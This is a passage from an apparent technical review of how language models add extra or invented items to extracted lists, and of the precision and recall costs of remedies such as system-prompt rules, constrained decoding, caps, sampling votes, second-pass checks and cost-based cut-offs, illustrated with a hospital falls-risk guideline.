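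A more lenient test can class fewer of the same entries as invented. An exact text search fails to find 53.4% of the extra entries written when a minimum was shown, but the labeling software classes only 29.5% as invented because it also accepts close paraphrases. Qian's search was deliberately lenient, so its 1.2% is a lower bound on the invented share. The share it failed to find ranged from 0.2% to 11.2% across models and kinds of item.

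The estimates are therefore compatible. Models seldom invent items when a long document contains many names to copy, and they do so more often when they are asked for more items than a short document contains. None of these figures measures the share of items that came from memory, because a model can also remember an item that is in the text.

### Items with two sources

Even a perfect test could not always assign an item to one source, because an item can draw on both. When GPT-5.5 called a customer "frustrated" without a transcript, the facts about priority and earlier calls came from the ticket, but the assumption that such customers are usually frustrated came from the model. Whether the answer counts as invented or as based on the ticket depends on how strict the test is.

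Parkinson's disease could also have two sources. Suppose a tester adds Parkinson's disease or kidney stones to the guideline as a reason for referral and gets these results.

| Condition | Listed when the guideline mentions it | Listed when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 60% | 10% |
| Kidney stones | 5% | 0% |

The model lists Parkinson's disease 60% of the time when the guideline mentions it. Removing the mention lowers that rate by 50 percentage points, so the document seems responsible for most of it. But kidney stones, which the model does not associate with falls, get the same mention and are listed at a rate 55 points lower, so the model's memory also seems responsible for most of the Parkinson's rate. The two effects add up to 105 points because both include the same 45 points, which arise only when the guideline mentions the disease and the model already links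 it to falls.

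## Whether a system prompt can hold a model to a fixed set

A system prompt can restrict a list by naming the permitted items, naming the source the model may use, or stating how many items to give. Models usually follow these rules, but each rule excludes only some kinds of extra items.

Suppose the hospital has a form with twelve permitted risk factors. The form includes the guideline's five factors, plus Parkinson's disease and dementia, but not anticoagulants. The system prompt tells the model to choose only from the form, use only the guideline and list no more than five factors. The guideline mentions dementia once, where it advises staff to invite a relative to the appointment.

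| The model's list | On the form | In the guideline | Five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct factors and Parkinson's disease | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four correct factors and anticoagulants | No | Yes | Yes |
| All five correct factors and dementia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four correct factors and dementia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The list with four correct factors plus dementia obeys every rule but still contains an extra item. The form permits dementia, and the guideline mentions it, though not as a risk factor.

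### Staying on the list of permitted items

Models rarely give answers outside a fixed set they learned in training. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, trained three small models to label messages between eBay buyers and sellers with any of 112 topics. On 39,172 test messages, the 1-billion-parameter model gave a label outside the set in 0.11% of cases, the 4-billion-parameter model in 0.14% and the 8-billion-parameter model in 0.26%.

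Most of the stray labels, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", were plausible. In eBay's live system, software replaces a common stray label with the permitted topic closest in meaning, or discards it. Discarding would be safer in the falls case, because the permitted factor closest to "anticoagulant medication" is probably "sedative medication", and that replacement would hide the error.

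*Zero-MELO* (2026) comes closer to testing a prompt alone. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models, suggested labels for video clips of small gestures, and the prompt required them to use the exact wording of a given list. Between 0.8% and 7.9% of the clips received at least one label that did not match the list. GPT-4o mini had both the lowest and the highest rate, on different sets of gestures, so adherence depends on the set as well as the model. These figures overstate the problem because a permitted label with slightly different wording also counts as a mismatch.

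When the permitted set is short and fixed, software can compare text to find items outside it, so these are the easiest extra items to remove. Permitted items that do not apply are much harder to find.

### Permitted labels that are wrong

The 8-billion-parameter eBay model almost never assigned a topic outside the set, but its F1 on these conversations, averaged over the topics, was only 0.54. Nearly all its errors therefore came from wrongly assigning or omitting permitted topics. GPT-4o wrote the answer key, so some of these may be errors in the key.

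One cause of such errors is that a label can mean more than its name suggests. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods in published papers with Jev, a general decision model that receives only the names of the labels. Jev scored lower than the original method on 34 test sets. On 18 of them, the main cause was a rule that the annotators had followed but the label name did not state. For example, Jev applied "Incitement to Violence" only in its literal sense, to 85 posts, while the answer key applies it to 150. A language model drafted these diagnoses and one of the researchers checked them, with only moderately good agreement.

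The hospital's form could cause the same problem. If "previous fall" means a fall in the past year, a model given only those two words will also list it for a patient who fell ten years ago.

Fixed sets often include a label for unclear cases, and models can overuse it. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), four chatbots labeled Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labeled 500 of the comments for comparison. The table shows how many of the 500 received each label.

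| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: Other | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment: Neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

Pramanik and colleagues call this pattern "label collapse" and attribute it to the closed set. But they told annotators to choose "Other", "Neutral" and "No" when unsure, and they also prompted the chatbots to prioritize neutral labels where appropriate. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok may have followed this instruction too readily. Claude used "Other" and "Neutral" much less often than people did, so the same instructions led to opposite errors in different models.

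### Choosing labels one at a time

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found that models do not treat a fixed set as separate yes-or-no questions, which would mean twelve questions for a form with twelve factors. They studied Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on tasks such as naming the emotions in a tweet, with ten worked examples in each prompt. They recorded the probability of every label in the set as the model wrote each label.

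The larger and further-trained models usually gave nearly all the probability to one label, wrote it, and then did the same with another. The second most probable label at one step did not reliably predict the label written next. On the tweets, when a model wrote a second label, it differed from the first step's second most probable label 48% to 69% of the time, depending on the model.

The probabilities also gave little sign of when a list would end, since they looked much the same when the model was writing its last label as when it was about to add another. A developer can't reliably shorten a list by dropping the factors that were less likely at the first step, because the model may give a factor almost no probability at that step and still list it later.

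The more examples in the prompt had several labels, the more often the model gave several labels. If the same is true of longer lists, sample answers with eight risk factors could lengthen the nurse's list even if the prompt never mentions a number. Stating a number carries a similar risk, since the experiments with minimum counts showed that models tend to treat stated numbers as targets.

Ma and colleagues also asked the larger Llama model about each label separately. A variant of F1 was higher than for the labels the model had listed on a set of emotions (0.43 versus 0.39), but lower on a set of moral values (0.51 versus 0.59). Asking twelve separate questions would therefore take twelve times as many requests and might not produce a better list. The tests covered only one family of models, which is now old, and most of the tasks were matters of opinion.

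### Sets too large for the prompt

Some fixed sets are too large to include in a prompt. SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of clinical terms, gives each term a numeric code. The training data of one commercial system alone covers 380,588 of these codes. A model without a list must produce the codes from memory.

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three models to find the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries and assign each one a code from a medical dictionary. They counted a code as invented if it was not in the dictionary's American edition. In another version of the test, a search supplied the five closest dictionary entries for each term, and the model had to choose one.

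| Model | Invented, share of all codes | Invented, share of distinct codes | Recall | Invented, with five candidates | Recall, with five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 55.3% | 0.003% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 31.8% | 0.003% | 25.2% |

Across versions without candidates, the models invented 11% to 19% of all codes and 19% to 55% of distinct ones. The share of distinct codes is higher because most invented codes appeared only once or a few times, while many real codes appeared many times.

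GPT-5.2 sometimes ignored the instruction to use SNOMED and gave codes from another dictionary. The Claude models more often made up numbers that looked like SNOMED codes. Software can catch most of these, because every real code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and nearly all invented codes fail that check. Retired SNOMED codes, which made up 3% to 5% of distinct codes, are easier to overlook.

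The models invented codes most often for short abbreviations, such as those for blood measurements. At least half of the phrases with the most invented codes had a real code in the answer key, so the models invented codes even where real ones existed. All three models invented more codes when the prompt supplied the exact phrases to code, possibly because they had less freedom to skip a phrase whose code they did not know.

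Choosing from five candidates almost eliminated invented codes but reduced recall, by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6. If the search leaves out the right code, the model cannot choose it. Precision also fell, from about 70% to between 16% and 20%. However, all three models scored higher on how well the coded stretches of text overlapped with the correct ones, so it is unclear how much worse the results were. Born and most of the co-authors work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival system whose output forms part of the answer key. This matters less for the count of invented codes, which depends only on the dictionary.

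### Keeping to the supplied documents

Studies of instructions to use only the supplied documents mostly measure whether a model keeps to its source, so they provide little evidence about items the documents mention only as background, such as anticoagulants.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, compared three instructions:

- use only the retrieved passages, and reply "I don't know" if they do not help
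- use the passages first, and memory if the passages are irrelevant
- use memory first, and the passages if unsure

In tests of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, some passages contradicted what the models had learned. On those passages, the context-only instruction raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points for Qwen models but lowered it by up to 10 for Llama models. An answer counted as correct only if the model also answered the same question correctly when the passage agreed with what it had learned. Some of the Llama models' loss may therefore come from questions they declined to answer when the passage agreed.

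When a passage agreed with the model's memory, the context-only instruction lowered accuracy by up to 17 points. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that a model got wrong only under this instruction. Between 52% and 98% of these errors, depending on the model and dataset, were "I don't know" responses, even though the passage contained the answer.

These models are old, and newer ones follow documents more closely. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, sentences with false facts, such as the wrong director for a film. When the prompt began "Based ONLY on document", the models gave the false answer nearly 100% of the time, as instructed. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

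The word "ONLY" had little room to improve the results, because with just the sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 already followed the document 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence in the same conversation. A nurse who asks about falls in general before opening the guideline might therefore get a less faithful list. Jeripity Venkata did not test whether "ONLY" would prevent this drop.

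A false director contradicts the one in the model's memory, but a guideline that never mentions Parkinson's disease doesn't contradict anything the model remembers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) is closer to the guideline case because it uses questions that the supplied material only partly answers. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts of questions that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Both models also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts that the material did cover.

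With the instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not become too cautious, but Llama withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material covered. The remaining errors were mostly overstatements, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a plain "No". This kind of error could add an item to a list. If the guideline notes that dizziness may contribute to falls in some patients, a model might list dizziness alongside the five established factors. The pilot was small, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was also a judge of the answers.

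Business prompts contain many more rules, and models break them more often. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) of Yellow.ai, which sells chatbots to companies, tested 13 models or model settings on 600 customer questions. The prompts set rules for scope, tone, format and procedure, and required the model to use only the supplied snippets of text. Each model or setting broke the rules between 660 and 1,330 times, or 1.1 to 2.2 times per question.

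In a separate check, 3% to 9% of answers contained unsupported information or wrongly treated unrelated text as relevant. The two measures were only loosely related.

| Model | Rule violations | Answers with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,061 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 1,094 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 8% |

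GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the snippets equally well, although Gemini broke many more of the other rules. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model that follows its formatting rules will also keep to the guideline. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, counted the violations. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the format conflicts with the instruction

A rule that works when a model answers in prose can fail when the model also has to fill in a schema. When Usman told models not to infer sentiment from posts whose replies they could not see, the fabrication rate in their prose answers fell from 39% to 4%. Those figures come from an earlier version of the task, so they cannot be compared with the prose results in the main test.

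With required fields, the instruction had no effect on four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided fabrication with or without it. The instruction eliminated fabrication only in Phi-4 14B, whose rate fell from 100% to zero because it filled every field with null.

Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer in all ten, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

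Phi-4 could write null only because the schema was text in the prompt. Constrained decoding with the same kind of required fields would have blocked null regardless of the instruction. When Usman enforced such a schema without the instruction, Phi-4 fabricated an answer in all 40 trials.

Usman points out that different teams often write the prompt and the schema, so a company can lose a safeguard without noticing when it switches from prose to JSON. The hospital should therefore test its system prompt with the schema in place. For example, the instruction "list only the risk factors that the guideline names" might work in conversation but fail once the schema requires a "main risk factor" and the retrieved document doesn't identify one.

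### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding can also hold a model to a fixed set. It gives every token that would break the schema a probability of zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. If the schema permits only the twelve factors on the form, no finished list can contain anything else.

Constrained decoding does not guarantee that a model will produce a list. In Usman's tests, a small Gemma 4 model using it returned nothing in 35 of 40 trials. It also returned nothing when the input contained the answer, so this was a technical fault rather than a refusal.

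The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the listed factors apply. Suppose the nurse asks which of the twelve factors appear in a patient's notes, and four of them do. Ignoring order and repeats, the software accepts any of 2¹² = 4,096 selections, only one of which is correct. It would accept a list of nine factors, but at least five of them would be wrong, so the list's precision would be at most 4/9, or 0.44.

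Blocking items outside the set can also make wrong items inside it more likely. Suppose the model has listed the four correct factors. In the illustrative figures below, each item counts as a single choice.

| What the model does next | Probability before blocking | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an item that is not on the form | 0.70 | 0 |
| Adds a permitted factor that does not apply | 0.18 | 0.60 |
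| Ends the list | 0.12 | 0.40 |

If the model adds a permitted but wrong factor with probability w and ends the list with probability s, blocking raises the first probability to w/(w + s). In this example, blocking lowers the total chance of an extra item from 0.88 to 0.60. But it more than triples the chance of an extra item that is on the form, and comparing the list with the form cannot detect that error.

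The test of medical codes suggests how much such a guarantee would help. When Born and colleagues supplied the exact phrases to code, 14% to 19% of the models' codes were invented, and 48% to 65% of the real codes were wrong. These results imply that invented codes made up only 20% to 32% of the errors. Restricting the models to real codes would prevent those errors, but the models could still choose the wrong real code.

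Software can also block a list of forbidden words and permit everything else. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a prompt by having models play Taboo in Italian. Players describe a target word without using it or any of five forbidden words. The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules.

| Model | Forbidden words stated in the prompt | Forbidden words blocked by software |
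|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% |

Blocking worked better than the prompt in two of the three cases. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which was not on the blocked list. The block also applied only to words, so a model could still express a forbidden idea with a synonym or a longer phrase. If the hospital blocked "Parkinson's disease", the model could still list "a neurological disorder that causes tremor".

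## What removing extra items costs in missed ones

Any step that removes extra items from a list can also remove correct ones. If the hospital's model lists only "previous fall", its precision is 1 but its recall is 1/5. How much a removal step helps depends on how many correct items it removes along with the extra ones, and on whether the system was listing too many items to begin with.

### Where current systems stand

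Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct items listed, so recall is higher than precision exactly when the list is longer than the answer key. This rule holds only roughly for averages over many documents, but comparing the two figures is still a quick way to check whether a system tends to list too much or too little.

By this check, the same model can do either. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) tested five models on 52 research articles from five disciplines. Some questions were about details of each study, such as its country or sample size, and others were about statistical methods, variables and pairs of related variables. In one pipeline, the model received all the articles from a discipline in a single prompt, while in the other it read each article separately and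 then merged the results.

| Model and items requested | Pipeline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, study details | All articles at once | 95.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, methods and variables | All articles at once | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, methods and variables | One article at a time | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4, methods and variables | All articles at once | 52.3% | 59.8% |
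| GPT-5.4, methods and variables | One article at a time | 60.5% | 72.5% |

Gemma missed half of the methods and variables when all the articles were in one prompt. Reading one article at a time raised its recall by about 22 percentage points and lowered its precision by only 4, so it went from listing too few items to listing slightly too many. GPT-5.4 listed too many methods and variables in both pipelines. A filter that helps GPT-5.4 could therefore make Gemma worse. One person wrote the answer key, so the absolute scores are less certain than the comparisons.

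Some wrong items appear in place of correct ones. When Gemma had to match each study's population with its location or sample size, its precision and recall were both 33.6% with all the articles in one prompt. It apparently gave about the right number of answers, but two thirds of them did not match the key. Deleting a wrong pair raises precision without lowering recall, but the correct pair is still missing. Many of these errors were answers that were right but less detailed than the key. When Tan and colleagues also accepted such answers, F1 on these questions, averaged over all the models, rose from 42.7% to 71.3%.

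Small models tend to list far too much. Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to fill in 17 fields, such as a dam's name and its minimum flow, from 209 passages of hydropower licenses (*Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*). In nine of twelve extraction runs with the three smallest models, which have up to 3 billion parameters, recall was between 0.93 and 1.00 but precision was 0.15 to 0.27. Those models filled in fields even when the passage contained no value. Requesting the fields in related groups raised Llama 3B's precision from 0.21 to 0.43 but lowered its recall from 0.95 to 0.62. GPT-4o mini, an older model, wrote the answer key, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

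Given the same prompt, one model can also list too many items and another too few. In *EPPCMINERBEN* (Fodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models assigned nine communication codes, such as "Information Giving", to sentences from messages between patients and clinicians. Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 57.7% and a recall of 72.4%, while QwQ 32B had 73.2% and 51.1%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's precision to 65.8% and lowered its recall only to 68.4%, but the examples lowered both figures for Gemma 2 27B by more than 10 points. All of these models are now old.

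Removing items would be the wrong remedy for most of the systems in *QO-Bench*, because their lists were already too short. The typical list from an ordinary retrieval system was half as long as the answer key, and the system returned nothing on 33% of the list questions. An agent that searched repeatedly returned nothing on 49%, and its typical list was a quarter as long as the key. Even when a model was given the articles that contained the answer, its typical list was only two thirds as long as the key. It returned an empty list on 91% of the questions that required combining two conditions, such as which firms both changed their chief executive and announced a merger in a given year.

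### Capping the list

Qian tested an output schema for the cyberattack reports that allowed at most three items in a list. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, precision on software vulnerabilities, pooled over all reports, rose from 0.060 to 0.381. But the average F1 per report rose only from 0.219 to 0.226.

Qian does not report recall under the cap. The answer key never has more than two vulnerabilities per report, so a cap of three leaves room for every correct one. The flat F1 suggests that the model sometimes left correct ones out. Suppose the answer key has one vulnerability for a report, and the model lists 15, including the correct one. F1 is then 2/16, or 0.125. If the model had cut the list to three and kept the correct one, F1 would have risen to 2/4, or 0.5. If this had happened for most reports, the average F1 would have risen sharply.

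There are two likely reasons why it did not. The model may often have kept the wrong three items. Or most of the very long lists may have come from a few reports, so shortening them changed the pooled precision much more than the average over reports. Both could be true, but only the first would mean that correct items were lost.

The cap worked somewhat better on attacker groups. The average F1 rose from 0.679 to 0.724 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.637 to 0.746 with GLM-5.3-Flash. For attack techniques, the average F1 fell with DeepSeek and rose with GLM. Most of these changes are within the margin of error.

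A cap also limits recall when the document has more correct items than the cap allows. If the hospital caps every list at five, the model's list for the falls guideline can still be perfect, provided the model puts the five correct factors ahead of anticoagulants. But for a guideline with nine risk factors, recall can't exceed 5/9.

### Keeping items that recur across samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and keep the items that appear in enough of the answers. The idea is that the model will repeat items the document clearly supports, while the extra items will vary from answer to answer. Suppose the hospital's model answers the nurse's question five times, with these results.

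| Candidate | Lists that include it | One of the guideline's five? |
|---|---|---|
| Previous fall | 5 | Yes |
| Muscle weakness | 5 | Yes |
| Poor balance | 5 | Yes |
| Sedative medication | 4 | Yes |
| Anticoagulant medication | 4 | No |
| Parkinson's disease | 3 | No |
| Impaired vision | 2 | Yes |
| High cholesterol | 1 | No |

The hospital could keep items with at least two votes, or only those with all five.

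| Cut-off | Items kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 votes | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| All 5 votes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The stricter cut-off removes both remaining extra items but also two correct ones. A simple majority, three votes or more, has a lower F1 than the other two cut-offs, at 0.73, because it drops a correct item, impaired vision, and keeps both extra ones, anticoagulants and Parkinson's disease. No cut-off gives the correct list, because anticoagulants have more votes than impaired vision.

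Majority voting exaggerates the model's existing tendencies. If the model includes an item in 40% of its lists, and the samples are independent, the item appears in at least three of five lists only 32% of the time. For an item it includes in 60% of its lists, the figure is 68%. Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones slightly more common, and it drops correct items that the model usually omits.

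Qian took five samples of each part of a report and ranked the extracted items by how often they recurred. For attacker groups with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, precision was 0.50 among the top 30% of items and 0.32 overall. The top 30% therefore contained about 0.3 × 0.50/0.32, or 47%, of the correct groups that the model had found, so keeping only those items would have lost more than half of the correct groups.

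The ranking worked much better for vulnerabilities. The top 20% of items contained 96% of the correct ones, so discarding the rest would have lost only 4% of them. But precision started so low, at 0.05 to 0.06, that it reached only 0.17 to 0.19 even among the top 30%.

Even the items that recur most often can be wrong. Of the first 13 attacker groups in the ranking, 11 were wrong, so requiring more agreement between samples would have made that list worse. When Qian planted fake vulnerabilities in the reports, they recurred in 89% of samples on average. The model can repeat the same mistake because it receives the same sentence each time.

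Counting how often each name occurs in the report ranked attacker groups better than voting did. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, counting raised precision in the top 30% to about 0.69. This makes sense if a report names its main attacker many times and others only in passing. The same count slightly lowered precision for attack techniques, which reports often describe without using their standard names. Similarly, a guideline on falls might mention falls on every page but each risk factor only once.

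### Checking each item in a second pass

In a second pass, a model checks each listed item against the source text and decides whether to keep it. The effect depends on how often the model keeps correct items and how often it keeps wrong ones. GLM-5.3-Flash rejected about half of the wrong items that appeared in the report, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected few of them.

Applying each model's acceptance rates to its results for attacker groups gives an estimate of what the check would do.

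| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

GLM's check would lower recall by 13 points and raise precision by about 12, which improves F1 because precision starts so low. DeepSeek's would lower recall by 6 or 7 points with almost no gain in precision. A developer can measure this tradeoff by running the check on a small labeled sample that includes background mentions.

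Yoon and colleagues measured such a trade-off directly on the hydropower licenses. GPT-OSS 20B checked the values it had extracted under a "moderate" standard, which allowed differences in format but required exact numbers. Precision rose from 0.70 to 0.85, and recall fell from 0.58 to 0.37. For every 100 extracted values, the check removed about 48, of which about 25 were correct. It removed three quarters of the wrong values, but F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

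Their results for other models are harder to trust. A check that only removes values cannot raise recall, yet Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.49 to 1.00 after checking. Something else must have changed between those runs, such as how the software scored them.

### Requiring a quotation

Developers can also require the model to support each item with a quotation, then use software to check that the quotation appears in the document. Like a plain text search, this check should catch unsupported items but not anticoagulants, because the model can quote the paragraph on injuries.

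The strictest check that Yoon and colleagues tested comes close to this rule. It rejected any value that the text did not support word for word. GPT-OSS 20B's precision rose from 0.70 to 0.73, and its recall fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Llama 70B's precision rose more, from 0.59 to 0.69, and its recall fell less, from 0.88 to 0.86. But the published rejection rates, 63% for GPT-OSS and 7.5% for Llama, do not fit these changes, so the results are weak evidence.

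Exact matching can remove many correct items when the correct answer is a standard term. In Qian's main test, only 24% to 40% of items, depending on the model, had near-exact support in the evidence. A program that rejected the rest would have removed most of each list, probably including many correct attack techniques that the model had listed by their official names. Barali and Paudel used a simpler check that searched the document for each entry, and it rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

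Asking for evidence without checking it may not help. When Qian removed the evidence from the output schema, the average F1 for attacker groups stayed at 0.68 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and rose from 0.64 to 0.72 with GLM-5.3-Flash, so the request for evidence had evidently not been keeping extra groups out.

### Filtering passages before the model answers

A filter can remove the paragraph on injuries before the model sees it, so the model has no mention of anticoagulants to copy. But if the filter discards the only passage that mentions a risk factor, that factor is lost, and no later check can restore it.

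*QO-Bench* shows how large this loss can be. The researchers ranked passages with two search methods and a second ranking pass, then measured what share of the articles needed for each answer appeared among the top results.

| Passages kept | Needed articles included, all questions | Questions that combine two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 48.6% | 20.5% |
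| 200 | 53.7% | 24.9% |

Cutting the number of passages from 30 to 10 would lose more than a third of the needed articles that had reached the model. The benchmark does not report precision at each cut-off, so we can't tell from it what the shorter prompt would gain. The losses should be smaller for a single guideline, where the answer is usually in one or two places, than for a collection of 22,984 news articles.

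Splitting up the text is an alternative to discarding it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, Gemma 4 read one article at a time, which made each prompt much shorter while still covering every article. This raised recall a great deal and lowered precision slightly, so it suits systems that miss too many correct items.

### Allowing a short list

Telling a model that it may return fewer items than requested is easy to implement, but Barali and Paudel found that it raised the share of correct items missed from 18% to 24%. Models also don't always leave things out when allowed to. The hydropower prompts included an instruction to return null for missing information, but the smallest models still filled in nearly everything. Yoon and colleagues also tried asking first whether each field was present, then extracting values only for those marked "yes" or "maybe". GPT-OSS 20B's precision fell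 from 0.70 to 0.02 and its recall from 0.58 to 0.15. Excess caution alone would not lower precision, so the two-step process seems to have broken down, which does not show that the idea is unsound.

### Why no cut-off separates correct items from extra ones

Most of these remedies in effect score each item and keep those above a cut-off. A perfect score would rank every correct item above every extra one. An imperfect score is more useful if it is calibrated, meaning that items scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, because a developer can then predict how many errors a cut-off would let through.

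A model's stated confidence usually doesn't help separate correct items from extra ones. In Qian's tests, more than 97% of the stated scores were between 80 and 100, so a cut-off of 80 would remove almost nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave planted vulnerabilities an average score of 98.0 and GLM-5.3-Flash gave them 85.6, about the same as real ones. GLM's scores did rank attacker groups better than voting did, but DeepSeek's added no information beyond how often the report mentioned the item.

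Calibration can also look better than it is when the set of permitted items is large. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, studied this problem with news topics and medical codes. Suppose a model reads 1,000 medical notes and assigns a certain code to 20 of them with 90% confidence, but only 10 of the 20 should have it. For the other 980 notes, it correctly gives the code a probability of zero. The standard measure weights each group by its size:

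20/1000 × |0.5 − 0.9| + 980/1000 × |0 − 0| = 0.008

Half of the assigned codes are wrong, even though the error is less than one percentage point. Henning and colleagues instead give equal weight to cases where the model assigns the code and cases where it does not, which makes the error (0.4 + 0)/2, or 0.2.

They also calculate the error separately for each code, because overconfidence about one code can cancel underconfidence about another. By their measure, calibrating language models on such tasks remains unsolved. Retrieval improved both accuracy and calibration, but smaller models trained specifically for the task still did better.

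A model can score invalid options above valid ones even before it finishes an item. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 14 models rank possible next tokens in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. The researchers completed the text from many different tokens and had a language model judge whether each result was valid. Valid tokens were mixed with invalid ones far down the ranking, so a strict cut-off excluded many valid tokens and a loose one let in invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

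The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If excluding invalid tokens also discards 20% of the valid continuations at every step, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the valid texts are still possible after ten steps. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the share of valid texts still possible shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps.

Lists drawn from documents may be an easier case, because the document narrows the choice at each step. But the same problem would arise if "anticoagulants" ranked above "impaired vision" as the next item, because raising the cut-off would then remove "impaired vision", the correct item, first.

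A cut-off that works on one set of documents may also fail on another. When Qian moved to 30 newer reports, ranking items by recurrence still raised precision, but Qian had to reset the cut-offs. The hospital should retest its cut-off before using it on a new kind of guideline.

### Setting the cut-off by the cost of each error

If every cut-off lets through some extra items or loses some correct ones, the choice should depend on which error does more harm. Let E be the cost of listing an extra item, M the cost of missing a correct one, and p the probability that an item is correct. Listing the item has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pM. Listing it is better when

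p > E / (E + M)

If listing a wrong item is as harmful as missing a correct one, the cut-off for including an item is a 0.5 probability that it is correct. The F1 score also implies a cut-off, but it depends on how well the system performs and not on how harmful each error is.

A model might be asked to list a patient's drug allergies from old medical records. If it misses one, a doctor may prescribe a drug that causes a severe reaction. If it lists one the patient doesn't have, the doctor may avoid the best drug, but this usually does less harm. If missing an allergy does 19 times as much harm as listing a false one, the model should list any allergy with more than a 5% chance of being real.

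An extra billing code charges someone for care the patient did not receive and can lead to penalties. A missed code loses the hospital income, though the hospital can often add the code later. If an extra code costs four times as much as a missed one, the cut-off is 0.8.

Since the model's confidence is unreliable, the hospital needs to estimate p from labeled examples. It could ask the model for five lists per record, count each list that includes an item as a vote for it, and have staff mark which items are correct. It could then calculate the share of correct items at each number of votes. It should do this separately for allergies and billing codes. The illustrative table below uses the same shares for both to show how the consequences of errors alone change the decision.

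| Votes | Share correct in the labeled sample | Allergy list (cut-off 0.05) | Billing list (cut-off 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | 70% | Keep | Remove |
| 3 | 45% | Keep | Remove |
| 2 | 20% | Keep | Remove |
| 1 | 4% | Remove | Remove |

Some uses need both extra and missing items to be rare. If a program only counts the items, a single error of either kind makes the total wrong. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the models' lists of methods and variables had an average F1 of 51%. The final answers based on those lists were mostly counts, and only 2.3% of the final answers were exactly right.

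Human review also makes extra items less harmful. A pharmacist who checks the allergy list with the patient can quickly strike out a wrong entry, but finding a missing allergy takes much longer because the pharmacist has to search the records again. No cut-off can restore an allergy that appeared in none of the five lists.
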